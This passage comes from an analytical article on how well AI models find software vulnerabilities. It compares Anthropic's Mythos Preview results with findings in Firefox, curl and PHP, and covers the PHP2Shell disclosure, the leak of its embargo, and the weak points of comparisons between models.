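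The objection is somewhat weaker than it was in June, because the dashboard now lists about a hundred CVE records with the affected projects, and outsiders can compare those findings with the maintainers' own advisories. The ledger also contains digital fingerprints of reports, like those Anthropic posted in April. But more than 30,000 of the 37,966 candidates have no ledger entry.

Schneier also wrote that Mythos Preview is no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The missing data makes his claim hard to support too, as a commenter on the post replied.

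### Three rates, and the flaws that nobody found

| Rate | Question it answers | November figure |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | How often is a checked report a real flaw? | 6,009 of 6,376 (94.2%) |
| Severity agreement | How often do outside firms give the same rating as the model? | 1,643 of 1,868 (88.0%) |
| Repair rate | How many disclosed flaws have maintainers patched? | 629 of 5,087 (12.4%) |

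A search can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If a model reports 100 trivial flaws, all real, and correctly rates them as low severity, its true-positive rate and severity agreement are both 100%, but maintainers may sensibly fix none of them. Another model might report five critical flaws and 95 false alarms. Its true-positive rate is only 5%, but users may benefit more if maintainers find and fix the five real flaws.

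The three rates don't show how many flaws the model missed, because nobody knows how many the software contained. A search could have a true-positive rate of 94% whether it found 90 of 100 flaws or 90 of 9,000.

Researchers can make a rough estimate by comparing two independent searches of the same software. If one finds *a* flaws, the other finds *b*, and *m* appear in both, the total is about

*ab*/*m*

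In the *CyberGym* search of 431 projects, GPT-5 found 22 previously unknown flaws and GPT-4.1 found 7, with four in common. The formula gives a total of about 39, so GPT-5 would have missed at least 40% of them. The true total is probably much higher, because two language models tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same difficult ones. The same estimate can't be made from Anthropic's dashboard, because it has no second search to compare.

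## Firefox, curl and PHP: three projects examined with AI models

Anthropic's dashboard combines results from more than a thousand projects, so it shows little about any one of them. The developers of Firefox, curl and PHP have each described what AI searches of their software found. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview had found. curl's developers accepted one reported vulnerability. PHP's developers, who maintain the programming language that about 70% of websites use, fixed two, but both let a stranger run code on a web server.

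### 271 fixes in Firefox 150

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes early experiments in which models such as GPT-4 read risky code and listed possible flaws. Too many were false positives for the method to be practical. In February 2026 Anthropic sent Mozilla a first set of real flaws, and Mozilla then built its own harness on top of its fuzzing system. In this harness, an agent must write and run a test for each flaw it suspects, so it can discard those it can't reproduce.

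People still did much of the work. Engineers first watched the agents and adjusted their instructions. Mozilla used staff judgment and automatic signals to choose which files and functions to search, and ran many agents in parallel, each on one file. It compared the findings with known bugs to remove duplicates, then rated each flaw, wrote a patch and tested it. Over 100 people contributed code.

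Mozilla rated the 271 flaws as follows:

| Rating | Meaning | Number |
|---|---|---|
| High | Normal use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw | 180 |
| Moderate | The flaw would be high, but the victim would have to take unusual and complex steps | 80 |
| Low | The flaw is a nuisance, such as a harmless crash | 11 |

Mozilla rated none of the flaws critical because it reserves that rating for flaws that are already public or that attackers are already using. It usually bases a high rating on the type of memory error and assumes that an attacker could exploit it with enough effort, which saves engineers from building an exploit for every flaw. A high rating therefore doesn't mean that anyone has a working exploit.

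An attacker would generally need to combine several such flaws to take over a computer. Several of the 12 reports Mozilla published describe ways out of the browser's sandbox, which would help only an attacker who had already used another flaw to gain control inside it. The logs also contain many failed attempts at a kind of escape that outside researchers had used in the past and that Mozilla had since blocked entirely by changing Firefox's design.

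In 2025 Mozilla fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month. In April 2026 it fixed 423:

| Source of the bugs fixed in April | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other AI models in the same harness | About 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | About 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

A count of CVE numbers would miss most of this work because Mozilla groups the bugs its own staff find under shared CVE numbers. In Firefox 150, three CVE numbers cover 316 of these bugs. VulnCheck's count of CVE numbers credited to Anthropic can therefore include only a tiny part of what Mythos Preview found in Firefox.

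Anthropic notes that the 271 flaws are more than ten times as many as Mozilla found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* gives the earlier number as 22, a ratio of about 12. But Mozilla had also built a new harness after the first reports arrived, and it credits the improvement to better techniques as well as better models. Even with Opus 4.6, the new harness found what Mozilla calls an impressive number of unknown vulnerabilities.

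Mythos Preview may also have had a harder task, because Mozilla had already fixed some of the flaws that Opus 4.6 could find. Without a test of both models in the same harness, on the same version of Firefox and with the same number of runs, it is unclear how much of the twelvefold increase came from the model.

According to The Next Web, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". Mozilla's engineers wrote in May that they had not yet done so. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that the technology favours defenders if they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Mozilla had a large staff to write its patches, which many open-source projects lack.

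### One accepted vulnerability in curl

Phones, cars, televisions and servers use curl. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer to try Mythos Preview through Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project. He never received access, so someone who already had it scanned curl for him, and he received the results on 6 May 2026.

The scan covered 178,000 lines of code and produced a list of five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of checking, the curl security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false positives, because curl's documentation already described the behaviour. The team considered the fifth an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty bugs not classed as vulnerabilities, and very few of those were false positives.

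One correct finding in five is far below the 90.6% true-positive rate that Anthropic reported that month for open-source findings the model had rated high or critical. If each curl finding had a 90.6% chance of being right, the chance of at most one in five being right would be about 1 in 2,800, so these findings were not typical. The probable reason is that none of them was a memory error, the type that a checking tool can confirm. In the three false positives, the model seems to have been right about what the code did but wrong about what curl guarantees its users, a mistake that running a test would not have corrected.

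Stenberg concluded that "the big hype around this model so far was primarily marketing", since he saw no evidence that it found flaws better than earlier AI tools did. He also concluded that AI tools find security flaws significantly better than any traditional code analyser.

The evidence for the second conclusion is stronger. The curl developers had used fuzzing, strict compiler settings and traditional analysers for years. Even so, in the eight to ten months before the Mythos Preview scan, AI tools from AISLE and ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more CVE numbers. Stenberg explains that such tools can detect when code contradicts its own comments or the rules of a network protocol, and can check configurations that older tools can't run. But he has not yet seen one report an entirely new kind of flaw.

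Stenberg's first conclusion rests on an uneven comparison. The other tools had months to examine curl, while Mythos Preview was run once, by someone whose instructions and budget he didn't know. He acknowledges that the earlier tools also had more and easier bugs to find. A reader commented that the model might have found more if it had been used more thoroughly.

Later reports support that possibility. Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* reports that the curl team had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication by the end of May. One was presumably the flaw Mythos Preview found, which Stenberg planned to publish with the same release. The other eleven or so came from elsewhere. Some may have been reported before the scan or involved newer code, but the scan probably missed several flaws that other people found within weeks.

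### From bad reports to too many good ones

Maintainers' complaints about AI reports changed during 2026. Mozilla recalls that such reports were known mostly as "unwanted slop" only a few months earlier. Producing a plausible report took seconds, but discovering that it was wrong took much longer. heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* notes that Stenberg was still complaining about bad AI reports early in the year, and that curl stopped paying rewards for reported flaws.

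Around March, curl began to receive detailed security reports of much higher quality. By late May, it was getting more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. For each report, someone has to verify the flaw, judge its severity, write a patch, work out when the flaw first appeared and write an advisory.

Stenberg now spends almost all his time on this and worries about his colleagues' health, though he regards every fix as an improvement. The curl team has rated every vulnerability of the last few years low or medium severity, except for one in October 2023 that it rated high.

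PHP's developers also still receive many bad reports. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) states that from July to mid-October the security team published 15 CVE numbers and handled more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI tools help check reports and group those with the same cause, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch.

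### Two critical flaws in PHP

On 21 October 2026, PHP released fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had named PHP2Shell. Both scored 9.2 out of 10 on the CVSS scale (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). AI companies presented the discovery as a success for their models, but PHP's developers had come close to finding one of the flaws two years earlier.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | While fixing a problem from an outside audit, a PHP developer sees the first signs of one flaw |
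| Earlier in 2026 | The PHP Foundation and Alpha-Omega scan PHP with Mythos Preview |
| 30 July | The security firm Calif begins an audit under an OpenAI programme |
| 11 August | Calif reports an attack based on the 2024 problem, and OpenAI independently reports the same cause |
| 24 August | Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reports further ways to attack |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports more |
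| 21 October | PHP releases the fixes |

In 2024 the security team suspected that an attacker might be able to exploit the problem, but nobody had found a way. Every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking third-party PHP extensions. The team decided by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so the work stalled repeatedly. The PHP Foundation calls the delay a structural failure. The first flaw was only partly a zero-day, because PHP's developers knew about the underlying fault but not how dangerous it was.

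Calif's researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Wiz used the same model along with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and its own tool, Wiz Atlas. Constantin reports that Calif used only generally available models and no special tools, and that its researchers considered knowledge of PHP's history more important than the model. Calif added that no model could yet find every bug from a simple request. Experts seem to have directed Calif's search with a model's help, so it doesn't meet the definition of autonomous discovery.

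The title of OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* refers to agents uncovering critical vulnerabilities, but the text says that Calif identified the flaw "using" the model. It also credits PHP's maintainers with leading the repair. From 11 August, the repair was the top priority for everyone at the PHP Foundation who worked on security, and they eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. The models may have helped most by demonstrating the danger, since the team could no longer put off a difficult decision once it had seen a working attack.

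### What followed the leak

The developers planned to publish the fixes on 22 October, but the news leaked two days earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* traces the leak to a forum user who did not know about the embargo. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, describes two further breaches. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack. Copies kept circulating after Calif deleted it, and the PHP Foundation says they sped up others' efforts to build exploits.

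Then Chainguard, which distributes ready-made software packages, shipped the fix before PHP did. Attackers could study the repaired software while most users were still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of exploits justified the decision. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that the evidence does not support those reports. The PHP Foundation also watched several supposed exploits spread on the evening of 20 October and found none that worked.

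However, at least one attacker may have known about the flaws before the leak. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the release, about three days before the leak.

PHP brought the release forward by one day. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, and the cybersecurity agencies of Britain and the EU advised organisations to disconnect affected systems. Whittaker judged on 30 October that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks (*PHP had a rough week for security*, 2026).

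Some attacks succeeded. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports that attackers breached a European government body and obtained scrambled passwords and login secrets, and that there were signs they used an AI agent. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that attacks on targets in four countries compromised 24 firewalls. It is hard to say how many of these attacks the leak caused, because attackers can also learn about a flaw by studying an official patch.

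Many servers will remain at risk. Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 (15%) of them on versions too old to receive the fix. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems may never get a patch. Getting patches to users quickly, Schneier's second condition, is therefore much harder for PHP than writing the fix was.

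### Why the three results differ

The totals of 271, one and two say little about which project has the safest code, because the searches were so different.

| | Firefox | curl | PHP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checks | Fuzzing, outside reports and a first set of AI findings | Fuzzing, paid audits and 200 to 300 fixes prompted by AI tools | An audit in 2024 and a scan with Mythos Preview |
| Search | Many agents working in parallel, each on one file | One scan | Audits by several companies over several weeks |
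| Who directed it | Mozilla's engineers | An outsider | Security researchers |
| Result | 271 flaws, 180 of them high | 1 low flaw | 2 critical flaws |

Firefox's size alone could account for much of the difference between its 271 flaws and curl's one. At curl's rate of one accepted flaw per 178,000 lines, a program would need about 48 million lines to contain 271, and Firefox has tens of millions if we count its tests and the libraries it includes. The comparison is very rough, because a rate based on a single flaw could easily be several times too high or too low.

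AI tools had already examined curl and probably led to fixes for many of the flaws that Mythos Preview would otherwise have found. PHP had received less attention. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) reports that Quarkslab's 2024 audit found 27 issues, 17 of which affected security. But the budget covered only the most critical parts of the code.

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, and only one of them found the 27-year-old flaw. A single scan of curl could easily miss a flaw this hard to find, while Mozilla's system gave its agents many more chances to find one.

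The three projects define a vulnerability differently. Mozilla counts a dangerous type of memory error even if nobody knows how to exploit it. The curl team rejects a report if the documentation already warns users about the behaviour. In 2024 PHP's security team gave one flaw lower priority than other problems, partly because it knew of no working attack. Under Mozilla's rule, that flaw might have received a high rating straight away. Mozilla's approach produces higher vulnerability counts and more work on flaws that may be harmless, but it makes a dangerous one less likely to wait two years for a fix.

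### Was Mythos Preview better than its rivals?

Schneier cited no test when he denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and Stenberg based a similar opinion on one scan. Anthropic, by contrast, quotes the security company XBOW, which called the model a "significant step up over all existing models" on its benchmark of attacks on websites. That benchmark measures skill at exploiting flaws, which may differ from skill at finding them in a large program.

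Comparisons with rivals also depend on how much of the search the testers had already done. AISLE gave its small models only the faulty function. Google's Big Sleep, an agent developed by its DeepMind and Project Zero teams, had a harder task in 2024, when it found an unknown memory error in the database program SQLite. It could examine the whole project, but the researchers gave it a starting point by describing recent changes and asking it to look for related faults in the current code.

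| Comparison | What the model or tool received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISLE's small models on FreeBSD | Only the flawed function, with background | Recognised the flaw, but often flagged the repaired function too |
| Big Sleep on SQLite | The whole project and a recent change as a starting point | One unknown memory error |
| Three AI tools on curl | The whole project | 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months |
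| GPT-5.6 Sol on PHP | The whole project, with guidance from experts | Helped to find a critical flaw |
| Other models in Mozilla's harness | Selected files from the whole browser | About 37 of the bugs fixed in April, compared with about 308 from Mythos Preview |
| GPT-5.5 in AISI's cyber tests | Security tasks and simulated networks | About as good as Mythos Preview |

The results on curl are the best evidence that rival tools could search a complete project well before Mythos Preview appeared. AISLE's system was one of the three tools, so these results support the company's case much better than its test on a single function does. They don't show that the tools matched Mythos Preview, because the tools searched curl before it did.

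Both flaws were still in PHP's code after Mythos Preview scanned it, and the PHP Foundation credits Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with revealing how dangerous the problem was. The case is good evidence that by August, experts could find critical flaws with models that anyone could use. It doesn't show which model would have found more in April with the same guidance, because Calif's researchers knew PHP's history and GPT-5.6 Sol came out about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

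Mozilla's figures favour Mythos Preview by about eight to one, but Mozilla does not report how many runs each model had. If the other models had only a tenth as many, they may have been just as productive per run. AISI's comparison of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 is fairer because both models took the same tests, but those tests did not involve searching a large real program for unknown flaws.

Anthropic makes a more modest claim than the one Schneier rejects. It says that many public models can already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, but cannot find the most sophisticated ones or exploit flaws as well as Mythos Preview. The exploit benchmarks give good support to the claim about exploiting flaws. The evidence suggests that Mythos Preview's lead in finding flaws was real when it appeared, but smaller than its lead in exploiting them, and that part of its success at Mozilla came from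 the harness and the scale of the search.

Researchers could use the Firefox fixes to build a better test. They could run several models in one harness on an older version of Firefox, with equal budgets, and count how many of the 271 flaws each model finds. They would have to use models trained before Mozilla published the fixes, because a newer model's training data might contain the answers. Mythos Preview would also have an advantage because it found all 271 flaws, so the researchers would need to add flaws discovered by fuzzing programs, people and other models.
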